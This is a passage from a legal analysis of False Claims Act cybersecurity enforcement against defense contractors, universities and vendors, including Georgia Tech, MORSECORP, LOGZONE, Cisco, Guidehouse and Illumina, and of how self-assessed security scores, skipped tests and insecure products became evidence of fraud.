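A completion date states when the contractor expects to finish, so it is false only if the contractor did not expect to meet it, and missing it is not in itself fraud. What the contractor expected is hard to prove from the date alone, but easier if nobody was working on the plan. The date can matter as much as the score, because an official may accept a poor score that a contractor promises to fix by summer. In the Aerojet case, too, the department's representative had been reassured that full compliance looked simple to achieve.

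Penn State agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million without admitting liability. Decker received $250,000, or 20 percent, and the university paid his lawyers another $150,000. Penn State told the newsletter that no sponsor had suggested anyone had compromised the information, and that the government's concerns were mainly about "documentation." That description fits the disputed dates but understates the other allegations, which included missing controls and an unsuitable cloud provider.

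Neither Decker's suit nor the agreement explains how the parties arrived at $1.25 million. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin* (2024) notes that the agreement names no amount for restitution, unlike nearly all of the initiative's earlier settlements. The firm suggests that without a breach the government may have had trouble proving a loss.

### Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab

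Georgia Tech contested its case in court, which made much more of the evidence public. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, who worked on the university's cybersecurity team, sued in July 2022. The government intervened in February 2024 and filed its own complaint that August. Dorsey & Whitney's *DOJ on Campus* identifies it as the first such complaint under the initiative. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) quotes emails, instant messages and sworn testimony at length, but the government selected that evidence and no court tested it.

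Most of the allegations concern Professor Manos Antonakakis's Astrolavos Lab, which studies cybersecurity, including how to identify who is behind a cyberattack. It worked on an Air Force contract from 2016 to 2021 and began one for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in October 2022. The government paid about $21.9 million on the first contract and $9.3 million on the second.

The lab had no system security plan until February 2020, more than three years after it began the Air Force work. That plan covered the servers and one laptop belonging to Antonakakis, but left out the other desktops and laptops that researchers used to connect to those servers. Kyle Smith, the compliance employee who drafted the plan, testified that an intruder who took over one of those machines could see whatever its user was viewing. The lab's head of IT, William Garrison, conceded that leaving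 the machines out "wasn't correct."

The government also alleged that the lab did not systematically run antivirus software until December 2021. Smith had recommended it in 2019, and Antonakakis replied by email that antivirus on individual machines was "a nonstarter." Smith testified that the compliance team gave way under pressure from Georgia Tech's leadership and let the lab rely on substitutes such as the campus firewall. Garrison believed the firewall scanned for viruses but later learned that nobody had turned that feature on. Researchers also took laptops off campus, where the firewall could not protect them.

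Craig and Koza learned about the missing software in late 2021 and told Rebecca Caravati, who oversaw government contracting at Georgia Tech. She had billing on the Air Force contract frozen, writing that invoices sent during a known violation "could be considered a false claim." Within days, the lab had antivirus software on its machines, after two years of internal requests had failed to get it installed.

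But according to the complaint, Georgia Tech never told the Defense Department about the problem or returned any money. In April 2022 it submitted one more invoice, for $265,490.51, for work done the previous July and August, when the lab still had no antivirus software.

The government treated Caravati's email as an admission that the earlier invoices were false, which goes too far. A cautious manager may stop billing because of the risk that an invoice is a false claim, without believing that it is one. The email is much better evidence about the April 2022 invoice, because by then Georgia Tech's managers knew about the violation and had discussed its possible legal consequences.

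### The score of 98

In late 2020 Georgia Tech's contracting office told the compliance team to write a security plan for the campus, score it and post the result. Blake Penn, who led the team, testified that scoring the whole campus was "beyond impossible." Georgia Tech had hundreds of separate computer systems, and most laboratories ran their own.

The team instead wrote a model plan describing what compliance would look like if everyone on campus used all of Georgia Tech's standard security products as designed. The team scored the model at 98 and posted the score on December 3, 2020, with the scope "enterprise." Penn later testified that the team had assessed a "fictitious environment," something like "a virtual lab." Jimmy Lummis, the official who approved the laboratories' own security plans, testified that practically all of them departed from the model.

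The government objected that no laboratory doing defense work had earned the score of 98. That score may well have been right for the imaginary laboratory in the model, and nothing in the complaint suggests that the team added up the deductions wrongly.

Georgia Tech never calculated a score for the Astrolavos Lab, but the complaint gives enough information for a rough estimate. Three of the antivirus requirements are worth 5, 5 and 3 points. If the lab had otherwise matched the model, which scored 98, its missing antivirus software would have lowered its score by 13 points, to 85. Gaps on the laptops outside the lab's security plan could have lowered it further.

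Caravati testified that she had warned colleagues about the posting because she was concerned that officials would take the number in the database for Georgia Tech's overall score. She called this "misleading." A contracting officer would have had no reason to guess that the campus plan named in the entry described a campus that did not exist, even if the entry can be read as disclosing its own limits because it named a campus plan and did not mention any laboratory.

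### The fundamental-research defense

In October 2024 Georgia Tech asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the cybersecurity rules did not apply because the work was fundamental research (Wilson, 2024, *Ga. Tech Says No Basis For Feds' Cybersecurity FCA Suit*). Fundamental research is basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Since 1985, federal policy has been to leave such results unrestricted unless the government classifies them. If a laboratory intends to publish everything it produces and receives nothing secret, it has no controlled unclassified information to protect. It then needs no score under the defense rules, and a mistaken score would not violate them.

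This defense can work even when a contract contains the cybersecurity clause. The Defense Department puts that clause in most of its contracts, but a contractor has to meet NIST SP 800-171 only if its systems hold protected information. The government therefore had to show that the lab's computers held such information.

It had a lot of evidence for the Air Force contract. The contract documents barred the release of any information without DARPA's approval, and Antonakakis had written in 2019 that some of his slides were so restricted that "I do not even email the slides to anyone." As the contract ended, Garrison set out to remove its controlled information from the lab's computers. He listed eight machines to wipe, and a student researcher warned him that deleting it all was "not an easy task."

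The DARPA contract, as first signed on October 5, 2022, covered only fundamental research. But a week earlier DARPA had stated on a security form that the contractor would receive, store or generate controlled information, and the lab had also asked for access to protected information before the signing. On November 7 the parties amended the contract to add tasks that were expressly not fundamental research. In August 2023 Antonakakis nevertheless signed a document attesting that the contract involved no controlled information. According to the government, at least four slides in his opening presentation to DARPA were marked as containing it.

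On this evidence, the defense looks weak for the later Air Force work and for the DARPA contract after the amendment. The laboratory's own staff were listing the computers that held controlled information, so it is hard to argue that the laboratory had none. Labels are not conclusive, because a researcher might mark a slide out of caution, and DARPA's paperwork was inconsistent for the contract's first month.

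The government could also fall back on a separate clause in the general federal procurement rules. That clause requires basic safeguards, including antivirus software, wherever a contractor holds government information not intended for public release, even if the information is not controlled. Georgia Tech could therefore have won on the assessment score and the security plan but still lost on antivirus.

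### Whether the false statements mattered

Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025) summarizes two further arguments that Georgia Tech made. One was that its invoices made no specific claims about cybersecurity. The government pointed to a line on each Air Force invoice certifying that the payments were "in accordance with the agreements." That line is weak evidence, because on the government's reading almost any breach of contract would make it false. The government had stronger evidence for the DARPA contract, because an official of the research corporation had signed a form in July 2022, as part of the bid, certifying compliance with the rule on posting scores.

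Georgia Tech also argued that any violations were not material, because the Defense Department had never asked about the university's security controls or tried to verify its score, and had kept paying after it learned of the alleged violations.

The government answered that posting a score was a condition of winning the contract. A 2022 memo from the department told contracting officers to verify before an award that a current score was in the database. The memo gives the government limited support, because an officer could follow it without asking whether the score was true. The rule also set no minimum, so an honest 85 would have satisfied it as well as a false 98. The government's stronger argument is that a score had to cover each system relevant to the contract. According to the government, the Astrolavos Lab had no score, and an officer who knew that could not have awarded the contract.

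Payment history also helped Georgia Tech, at least on the DARPA contract. DARPA signed the contract about three months after Craig and Koza sued, and it paid all 14 invoices. Georgia Tech sent the last one in April 2024, two months after the government joined the suit. DARPA did not formally demand that Georgia Tech fix the alleged violations until August 8, 2024, two weeks before the Justice Department filed its complaint. A jury might reasonably have wondered why DARPA waited if the violations were serious.

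The government could reply, as it had in the Aerojet case, that hearing an allegation is different from knowing it is true. DARPA's patience is also weak evidence about the Air Force contract. Georgia Tech had sent its last invoice on that contract before the whistleblowers sued, and the government alleged that Georgia Tech had never disclosed the violations.

### A settlement without a ruling

No judge decided any of these questions. The government filed a brief opposing dismissal, and in January 2025 Georgia Tech replied that the government had not adequately explained how the rules applied to the university (Wilson, 2025, *Ga. Tech Says Gov't Hasn't Shown Cybersecurity False Claims*). The case then went to mediation, and on May 28 the parties told the court they had a tentative settlement (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement*).

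Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit for $875K* reports that the judge denied the motion to dismiss after the parties said they were negotiating. Crowell & Moring write that neither side got a ruling on its arguments. The denial probably just cleared a motion that no longer needed a decision, so it should not count as a rejection of the fundamental-research defense.

Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* of September 2025. Craig and Koza shared $201,250 of it, or 23 percent. The corporation "strictly denies" the allegations, which is firmer language than Penn State's agreement contains.

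Georgia Tech's $875,000 payment was under 3 percent of the two contracts' value of roughly $31.2 million. Mondaq puts the potential liability at more than $90 million, an estimate that assumes the research was worth nothing to the government. The agreement labels half of the payment, $437,500, as restitution, which is about 1.4 percent of the contracts' value. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) called the total surprisingly small.

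Crowell & Moring think the settlement amount may reflect the strength of Georgia Tech's defenses and the absence of a breach. The firm defends contractors, so it has an interest in suggesting that contesting a case lowers the settlement, and Penn State also settled cheaply without contesting its case. Still, the materiality argument probably did reduce Georgia Tech's settlement. It might have failed at trial, but the government would have risked a ruling that made its other cybersecurity cases harder.

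### Which system does a score describe?

An assessment score means little unless the reader knows which computers it covers. The defense rules require a score for "each covered contractor information system" relevant to a contract, but the contractor decides what each system includes. Georgia Tech allegedly posted a score for a model instead of a real system, left most laptops out of the lab's security plan, and treated a contract that involved controlled information as though it did not. Each of these choices about scope would have made compliance look better without anyone having to lie about a particular control.

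Such errors are hard to find from outside. An official who recalculated the score from the model plan would have got 98 again. To find the problem, the official would have had to ask which laboratory used the plan, or visit a laboratory and look at a computer. Even insiders can miss such errors. According to the government, Craig, Georgia Tech's associate director of cybersecurity, did not learn that the lab had no antivirus software until about two years after the compliance team had agreed to let it go without.

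Unclear scope also gives the contractor a defense. If a rule does not define where a system ends, a compliance officer might honestly believe that a campus-wide score is acceptable. Georgia Tech would have had trouble making that argument, because Smith testified that he understood each laboratory needed its own score, and Caravati had objected to the posting. A university whose staff had never discussed the question would have a stronger defense, since liability depends on what the university knew or recklessly ignored. A contracting officer could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring the bidder to list the machines that will handle the information and give the score for those machines.

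### Why universities are exposed

A company can usually order its engineers to install antivirus software. University leaders formally have the same power, but they can find it hard to overrule a professor who wins large contracts. Former Georgia Tech employees told investigators that such researchers were like "star quarterbacks." One described a culture in which staff ignored the policy because they expected someone senior to overturn it. Georgia Tech's research corporation signed government contracts worth more than $1.6 billion between fiscal years 2019 and 2022.

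Responsibility for compliance is also divided within a university. At Georgia Tech, the research corporation signed the contracts and sent the invoices, the cybersecurity team posted the score, and the laboratory ran the computers. The people making promises to the government were therefore not the people running the computers. Decker's account of Penn State suggests that compliance can also vary within one university, since he said that his laboratory complied while other parts did not.

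Public universities have some protection from whistleblower suits because the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) that private relators cannot sue a state under the False Claims Act. That may be why the government brought its False Claims Act counts only against the research corporation, a separate nonprofit, and brought other claims, such as fraud and negligent misrepresentation, against Georgia Tech itself. A university that contracts through such a corporation may get little benefit from the state's protection.

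Universities also employ people like Craig, Koza and Decker, who know the rules and can see colleagues breaking them but may lack the authority to stop them. Julie Bracker, the lawyer who represented all three, told Report on Research Compliance in 2024 that she had filed 10 more whistleblower suits that were still under seal. She would not say whether any of the defendants were universities.

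## MORSECORP and LOGZONE: self-assessed scores contradicted by outside assessors

Georgia Tech could defend its score of 98 partly because nobody had scored the laboratory at issue. MORSECORP and LOGZONE, two other defense contractors, could not defend their scores as easily, because an outside assessor had scored each company more than 240 points below the score it had posted. MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025, and LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 in 2026.

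### MORSECORP's uncorrected score

MORSECORP is a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts. In its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted a list of dated facts, which Penn State and Georgia Tech did not do in theirs. The scores and their dates are therefore not in dispute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 21, 2021 | MORSECORP posts a score of 104 |
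| May 2, 2022 | It hires a consultant to look for gaps in its security |
| July 27, 2022 | The consultant reports a score of −142 |
| January 19, 2023 | Kevin Berich files a qui tam suit |
| March 9, 2023 | The government subpoenas the company about its cybersecurity |
| June 15, 2023 | MORSECORP posts a new score of 57 |
| October 2023 | It posts 82 |
| May 2024 | It posts 110 |

The company also admitted that from 2018 until September 2022 it used an outside email host without making sure the host met the federal security baseline. It had no consolidated security plan for its systems until January 21, 2021, the day it posted its score of 104. Because a score measures a company against its plan, the company had at most that day to check the score before posting it.

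The consultant told MORSECORP that it had implemented about 22 percent of the requirements, or roughly 24 of 110. The rest were missing or only partly done. A score of −142 means the company lost 252 of the 313 available points, so it can have met at most 12 of the 44 requirements worth 5 points each.

That number may overstate how exposed the network was. Of the 72 plans of action the consultant proposed, 28 dealt only with documentation, so some safeguards may have existed but been undocumented. MORSECORP also gained 199 points in less than 11 months, which suggests that some gaps were quick to close. But even if the consultant's score was 100 points too low, the true score was far below 104.

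The delay in correcting its score probably hurt MORSECORP most. The company left its score of 104 in the database for ten and a half months after hearing from the consultant. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, noted in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* that the company corrected the score three months after the subpoena. By then Berich had sued both the company and its chief executive. Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies him as MORSECORP's head of security.

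The government contended that MORSECORP kept submitting claims for payment until the end of February 2023, seven months after the consultant's report. Each invoice in that period could be a false claim, even though the rules at the time treated a score as current for up to three years and set no deadline for correcting one. A fairly innocent explanation for the delay is that a company that has just learned it scores −142 might want to fix the worst problems before posting a better score.

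The consultant's report is much weaker evidence about the earlier invoices. The settlement covers claims going back to January 2018, more than four years before anyone at MORSECORP saw the −142 score. To prove knowledge for those years, the government would have needed other evidence, such as the missing security plan or information from Berich.

MORSECORP did not admit that it acted knowingly or that its claims were false. The journalist Raywood reported that the company's spokesperson called the allegations "historic" and said it now complies with all cybersecurity requirements. Half of the $4.6 million was restitution. Berich received 18.5 percent of the total, or $851,000, and the company paid his lawyers another $198,616. Under the agreement, the government could still bring criminal charges, sue individuals or bar the company from future contracts.

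### LOGZONE's perfect score

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, managed property and inventory for the Naval Oceanographic Command at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. It won its first contract for this work in March 2021 and a second in November 2022. On October 13, 2021, it posted a perfect score of 110.

Both contracts allowed the government to assess LOGZONE's security itself. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' work for the Defense Department, did so and gave the company a score of −170 on February 2, 2024. That score is 280 points below the maximum, so LOGZONE must have failed at least 76 of the 110 requirements and met at most six of the 44 that carry 5 points.

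The agency carried out a medium assessment, in which government staff read a company's documents and question its employees but do not test its equipment. As with MORSECORP, poor paperwork may explain part of the result. LOGZONE received only about $682,000 under the two contracts in four years, and a business of that size might well have safeguards that nobody had written down. Still, a company that reports a score of 110 is claiming to have met every requirement, including those for documentation.

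In LOGZONE's settlement agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the alleged fraud is billing the Navy from May 2021 to March 2025 while knowing that the company had not met the security clause. The agreement gives both scores as background but does not list the posting of the 110 as a violation, whereas MORSECORP's agreement does cite the clauses on posting scores. The Department of Justice's press release, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, gives the −170 but omits the 110.

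The two scores therefore served as evidence in a case about invoices. Mayer Brown's *Alabama Defense Contractor to Pay $507,144* (2026) explains that the government treated the −170 as a sign of how far LOGZONE was from compliance. The 110 matters more for proving knowledge. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) describes the gap between the scores as part of the Justice Department's theory. That makes sense, because it is hard to check 110 requirements carefully and miss at least 76 failures. Perhaps whoever filled in the form at LOGZONE did not understand it, but claiming a perfect score without understanding the requirements looks a lot like reckless disregard.

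LOGZONE had one good argument against materiality, but the company settled, so no court considered it. The Navy kept paying LOGZONE for 13 months after the assessment. Under *Escobar*, payments made with actual knowledge of a violation weigh heavily against materiality, and the Defense Department's own assessors had measured this violation. The government could answer that the assessors and the Navy officials who approved the invoices were different people, or that the Navy needed time to find another supplier. Those answers might not have been enough for the later invoices. LOGZONE's argument does not apply to the invoices it sent before February 2024, when the government had only the company's self-assessed score of 110.

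LOGZONE admitted nothing, but it paid about 74 percent of what it had earned under the contracts, while Georgia Tech paid less than 3 percent. Half of LOGZONE's payment was restitution. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) calls the restitution significant, at more than a third of the contract payments, particularly for a company that was not selling cybersecurity. The outside assessor's score probably explains some of the difference, though a small company also has less money for a long lawsuit.

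The firm also stresses that the government's assessment, not a whistleblower, started the case. A government assessor can find a false score even if a small company has no employee who understands NIST SP 800-171 and is willing to sue over it.

### How an outside score becomes evidence

Without an outside assessment, the government has to prove a score false one requirement at a time. It needs witnesses to explain what each requirement means and what was on the network, and the company can defend many of its choices as reasonable readings of the standard. With an outside score, a jury can compare two numbers instead of working through much of that argument.

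The consultant's assessment also shows when MORSECORP learned that its score was in doubt. Before July 27, 2022, its managers could perhaps say they believed the 104 was accurate. After that they could still dispute the consultant's findings, but they could not claim to be unaware of them. The longer they left the old score in place, the less it looked like an honest mistake. LOGZONE's agreement contains nothing about whether the 110 stayed in the database after the assessment, so the comparable evidence in that case is that the company kept billing.

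An outside assessor scores the network as it is on the day of the assessment, so a low score doesn't by itself prove that an earlier, higher one was false. The consultant assessed MORSECORP 18 months after the company posted its score, and the government assessed LOGZONE after almost 28 months. If a score had dropped from 95 to 80, a company could plausibly say that its security had lapsed in the meantime or that the second assessor was stricter. But for a score to fall by 246 or 280 points, a company would have had to dismantle most of its security.

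### Whether contractors should avoid assessments

MORSECORP hired a consultant to find its cybersecurity problems, and the consultant's report became some of the best evidence against it. A contractor could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to get an outside assessment. The temptation to avoid one probably grew in July 2026, less than a month after the LOGZONE settlement, when the Defense Department suspended Phase II of CMMC and left more contractors free to choose whether to be assessed.

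The usual legal answer, that the Act's knowledge standard includes deliberate ignorance, helps only in some cases. If a security manager has warned that the score is wrong and the chief executive then cancels the assessment, the cancellation is evidence of deliberate ignorance. But a company that relies only on its own assessment is doing what the rules allow, and it would be hard to prove that it did so to avoid learning the truth.

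Avoiding a consultant does not remove the other evidence. Berich was MORSECORP's head of security and presumably knew roughly what state the network was in without being shown a score. LOGZONE could not choose whether the government assessed it. But government assessors visit few companies, so a contractor whose staff are loyal or uninformed might still get away with not checking its own security.

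A company that checks its compliance can also reduce the damages it owes under the Act by reporting violations within 30 days of learning of them. If MORSECORP first learned of its violations from the consultant, it had until August 26, 2022 to report them, almost five months before Berich sued. But posting a score of −142 might have lost the company new contracts, and it would have raised questions about several years of old invoices.

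Justice Department policy also gives credit in settlements for disclosing misconduct, cooperating and fixing the problem. Berg, a contractor, received such credit in a 2025 settlement after it investigated itself, identified the person mainly responsible and handed over facts the government did not have. But Berg began that investigation in response to the government's concerns, so its case is better evidence that contractors benefit from cooperating once the government is asking questions than that they benefit from looking for problems beforehand.

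Some companies have their lawyers commission the assessment, which may keep the report confidential. Investigators can still seek the facts about the network, and the company cannot honestly certify something it knows from the report to be false.

So the worry is justified for a company that has private doubts but no written warnings, and is unlikely to get a government visit. An assessment would give that company a duty to act and create a record if it didn't. A company whose own staff have been complaining for years gains very little by refusing an assessment.

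### The Hillmer prosecution

Requiring every contractor to get an outside assessment would remove the choice, but an assessor still depends on the company for much of what it sees. Prosecutors say Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a Virginia contractor, took advantage of this dependence. On December 9, 2025, a federal grand jury indicted her on two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit.

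Hillmer oversaw security assessments for a cloud platform that the company sold to federal agencies. Such a platform needs authorization under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which requires an approved outside firm to assess it at three stages. The Army hired the company in 2018 to provide a payroll, pension and benefits system under a contract that required a separate Defense Department authorization.

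The Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) alleges that from March 2020 to November 2021, Hillmer hid the platform's deficiencies from the outside assessors and told others to hide them during tests and demonstrations. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud*, the platform received a provisional authorization at FedRAMP's highest security level in July 2021. That month, an employee allegedly wrote to Hillmer that they had "dodged" the problem of multifactor authentication for now. FedScoop's *DOJ says government contractor misled agencies about platform’s FedRAMP compliance* reports that she replied with a fingers-crossed emoji.

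*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, a June 17, 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, suggests how this could have worked. Security plans in the authorization package allegedly described controls such as multifactor authentication and continuous monitoring as "fully implemented" when they were not. Presentations to assessors and Army officials allegedly used old diagrams of the platform. An assessor who reads a false plan and then watches a staged demonstration may approve a system that does not exist as described. A contracting officer might similarly have relied on Georgia Tech's score for a fictitious laboratory. The assessor's approval does extra harm because agencies trust it more than the company's word.

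Findings by an outside firm, Kratos, are central to this case too. Kratos allegedly warned Hillmer that the platform had not properly implemented more than 100 security controls and other requirements. Prosecutors now use its report to identify the controls they say she misrepresented. If they are right, Kratos's honest report did not stop the company from misleading the official assessors, but it did leave a record that prosecutors could use.

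Hillmer has pleaded not guilty, according to ProPublica. Her lawyers asked the court to make the government list each allegedly false statement, arguing that the indictment was too vague to prepare a defense. Judge Loren AliKhan refused in the June ruling because the government had already identified the key documents and five groups of controls. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a trial date, plea deal or verdict. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a False Claims Act suit. The wire fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

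The indictment does not name the company, but ProPublica identifies it as Accenture. Accenture told FedScoop that it had itself reported the matter to the government after an internal review. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which gives other companies some encouragement to investigate themselves, but Accenture said in December 2025 that it was still cooperating with the investigation.

An assessor chosen and paid by the company it assesses can be in an awkward position even if nobody lies to it. ProPublica found that FedRAMP encouraged assessors to share privately any criticism they did not want to put in their official reports. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, used this channel in 2020 to warn that they could not get enough information about one of its cloud products. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment, which recommended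 the product. LOGZONE did not pay the Defense Contract Management Agency's staff, which made it easier for them to report a score of −170.

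## Cisco, Guidehouse and Illumina: insecure products and skipped tests

Most of the defendants so far allegedly misreported the security of their own networks. Cisco, Guidehouse, Nan McKay and Illumina instead faced False Claims Act suits over the surveillance software, website and gene sequencers they sold. None of these cases depended on an assessment score, so the government and the whistleblowers had to identify some other falsehood.

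### Cisco's surveillance software

Cisco, the networking company, sold Video Surveillance Manager, software that let a customer run cameras at many sites from a central server. The software came from BroadWare, a company Cisco bought in 2007. Customers included the Secret Service, the Army and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to Constantine Cannon (2019), one of the law firms that represented the whistleblower.

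That whistleblower was James Glenn, who worked in security for NetDesign, a Danish company that resold Cisco products. NetDesign encouraged its staff to look for security holes in the software it used, and in October 2008 Glenn found that he could break into the surveillance server through a connected camera. By his account, anyone with access to one camera could watch, alter or switch off all the others, collect users' passwords and become an administrator without leaving a record. Many customers ran the server on the same network as their other computers, so an intruder might also reach those computers and perhaps the door locks.

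Glenn sent Cisco a report with screenshots and explained the flaw on a conference call that December. NetDesign fired him in March 2009, citing economic reasons. In 2010, he asked a relative to call the FBI about the system at Los Angeles International Airport because he had seen no sign of a fix. He filed his qui tam suit in May 2011.

The states that had bought the software contended in their settlement agreement with Cisco that the company knew about the problem by May 2008, before Glenn reported it. Cisco published a Best Practices Guide in February 2009 but did not publish a security advisory until July 2013. Computer Weekly reported that the public disclosure came four years and nine months after Glenn's first warning.

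The guide was Cisco's best defense. In a 2019 statement, Cisco said that BroadWare had deliberately made the software's architecture open so that customers could build their own applications. The guide included advice to pay special attention to adding security. On this account, customers knew the software was open by design. But advice to add security is much vaguer than a warning that anyone with one camera could take over the server. Glenn also alleged that the buyers were usually departments that managed guards and badges and knew little about software, so they were unlikely to work out the danger from general advice.

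The states contended that claims for payment were false if they came before the July 2013 advisory. Their theory therefore depended on Cisco's failure to disclose the flaw as well as on the flaw itself. Cisco sold older versions of the software until September 2014, but after the advisory customers could at least find out what was wrong with them. The federal settlement was broader, covering purchases from 2007 to 2014, according to Phillips & Cohen (2019), Glenn's other law firm.

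Cisco settled in July 2019 for $8.6 million, of which $2.6 million went to the federal government and up to $6 million to 15 states, the District of Columbia and local governments. It neither admitted nor denied liability in the agreement with the states, and said there was no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's security.

Glenn sued a decade before the Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, and the case settled more than two years before the launch. He could sue because the Act already covered suppliers that knowingly sold the government defective goods. But cybersecurity cases under the Act were rare before the initiative. *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority* (whistleblower.law, 2025) counts only two public ones, Cisco and Aerojet.

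Crowell's *An Opening Salvo for Cybersecurity FCA Cases* explains Glenn's two theories. The first was that Cisco had failed to tell agencies that the software did not meet federal information security standards, and the second was that the software's flaws made it worthless.

The first theory had a weakness, because those standards mainly bind the agencies. Adams relied on federal technology policies in the suit against Dell and lost in 2020, the year after Cisco settled. Glenn's version was somewhat stronger because he listed eight specific controls that the software allegedly violated and argued that agencies could not lawfully buy such software. A judge might still have asked where Cisco had promised to meet those controls.

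### New York's rental-aid website

In 2021 Congress gave states money to help low-income tenants pay rent during the COVID-19 pandemic. New York hired the consulting company Guidehouse on May 3 to run its program. Guidehouse's subcontractor, Nan McKay and Associates, was responsible for the website where tenants would apply. The site was due to open on June 1.

The contract required security tests and scans before the public could use the site. According to Guidehouse's settlement agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Nan McKay told Guidehouse around May 28, the Friday before the Memorial Day weekend, that it was having trouble with one of its testing tools and would probably not finish in time. Guidehouse took over the testing with a different tool but could not get it working in time either, and the site opened anyway at 9 a.m. on June 1.

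About 12 hours later, state officials told the companies that data from the program was appearing on the internet, and the site went offline overnight. Commercial search engines had reached personal information about a limited group of people. An outside investigator, whom Nan McKay hired in consultation with Guidehouse, found that no unauthorized party had viewed or used the information. The harm seems to have been small, although the Department of Justice's *Consulting Companies to Pay $11.3M for Failing to Comply with Cybersecurity Requirements* calls the information "compromised."

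In 2024 Guidehouse paid $7.6 million and Nan McKay $3.7 million. Both accepted responsibility for the facts above, including their failure to complete the required tests. They also agreed that testing might have prevented the exposure, but not that it would have. Guidehouse admitted a second violation, storing personal information for about five weeks in late 2021 in a cloud program that the state had not approved. It sought approval only after Nan McKay raised concerns.

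Neither company admitted liability. Arnold & Porter's *Two DOJ Priorities in One Settlement* (2024) slightly overstates what they conceded when it reports that both accepted responsibility for the "covered conduct." The agreements define that conduct as a *knowing* failure to test, but the companies' admissions cover only the paragraphs before that allegation.

The omission makes little practical difference for Guidehouse, which almost certainly knew that its own tool had failed. Nan McKay had a better argument that it did not know, because Guidehouse had said it would do the testing. Nan McKay's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice also does not establish whether anyone told the company before the launch that the second attempt had failed too.

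The agreements also leave out whether either company warned New York, which could have mattered a great deal at trial. If state officials knew about the missing tests but opened the site anyway because tenants urgently needed the money, the companies could have argued that the tests were not material to payment. Officials who did not know would have lost the chance to delay the launch by a few days.

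### Illumina's gene sequencers

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. Between 2016 and 2023 it sold them to federal agencies including the Army, NASA, the Smithsonian and the Justice Department. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who had worked on products already on the market, filed a qui tam suit in September 2023.

Her complaint, *United States of America ex rel. Erica A. Lenore v. Illumina, Inc* (2023), alleges that the software gave everyday users powers close to an administrator's by default. It also alleges that programmers had written usernames and passwords into the software, where other people could find them, and that Illumina had done too little to stop insiders from misusing patient data. Lenore alleged that a customer reported the first problem in October 2021 and that Illumina did not recall the software until August 2022.

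In April 2023 Illumina disclosed vulnerabilities in a second program, Universal Copy Service. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned laboratories about them in *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks* (2023). An intruder could take control of a machine remotely and make it give wrong results or none. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA gave one of the flaws the maximum severity score, 10.0, in *Illumina Universal Copy Service*.

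Illumina had itself reported these flaws to CISA and issued a patch. Neither the company nor the FDA had received any report of the vulnerability being exploited. Lenore called the recalls half-truths, alleging that Illumina knew other products had the same weaknesses and left them on the market.

The government's allegations, which appear in Illumina's settlement agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, were more about management than about any single flaw. It contended that Illumina had knowingly:

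- failed to build security into the design, installation and monitoring of its software
- given too little support to the people and systems responsible for product security
- failed to adequately correct design features that created vulnerabilities

It also contended that Illumina had falsely represented that the software followed cybersecurity standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and NIST.

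Illumina paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle the case, but denied these allegations and all liability. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement With Medical Device Company for Cybersecurity Violations* (2025) warns that the Justice Department and whistleblowers' lawyers are widening the scope of such cases. Lenore had also pointed to hundreds of millions of dollars in Medicare reimbursements connected with Illumina's products, but the settlement covers only the agencies' purchases of the machines.

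### Liability without a breach

According to the agreement, the government considered Illumina's claims false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred." A claim is true or false when the company submits it, and a later breach doesn't change that. A buyer who pays for a secure product and receives an insecure one has overpaid, even if no one ever hacks it.

No court has yet decided a cybersecurity case on this basis, but the theory fits the Act well because no element of liability requires a break-in.

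Nearly all software has vulnerabilities, so the theory would go too far if any vulnerability were enough for liability. A supplier that sells a program in good faith and later learns of a bug has not committed fraud. The government avoided this problem with Illumina by also alleging that the company had an inadequate security program, made false representations about standards, and acted knowingly. It is unclear how much of this the government would have had to prove at trial.

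A breach can still make a case much easier to bring. New York learned of the problem within a day because the data was already online. Cisco's customers had no known breach and allegedly went years without hearing about the flaw, and the government found out only because Glenn told it. A breach also gives a jury an obvious reason to think the missing security mattered.

### Which falsehood is easiest to prove

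A required test that nobody ran is the easiest of the three to prove. The contract set the deadline and the site opened on a known date, so a jury can understand without an expert whether the test was completed in time. Knowledge is also easier to show, because people who have skipped a test usually know it and often write to each other about the schedule. This may partly explain why Guidehouse and Nan McKay admitted the facts while Illumina denied the allegations.

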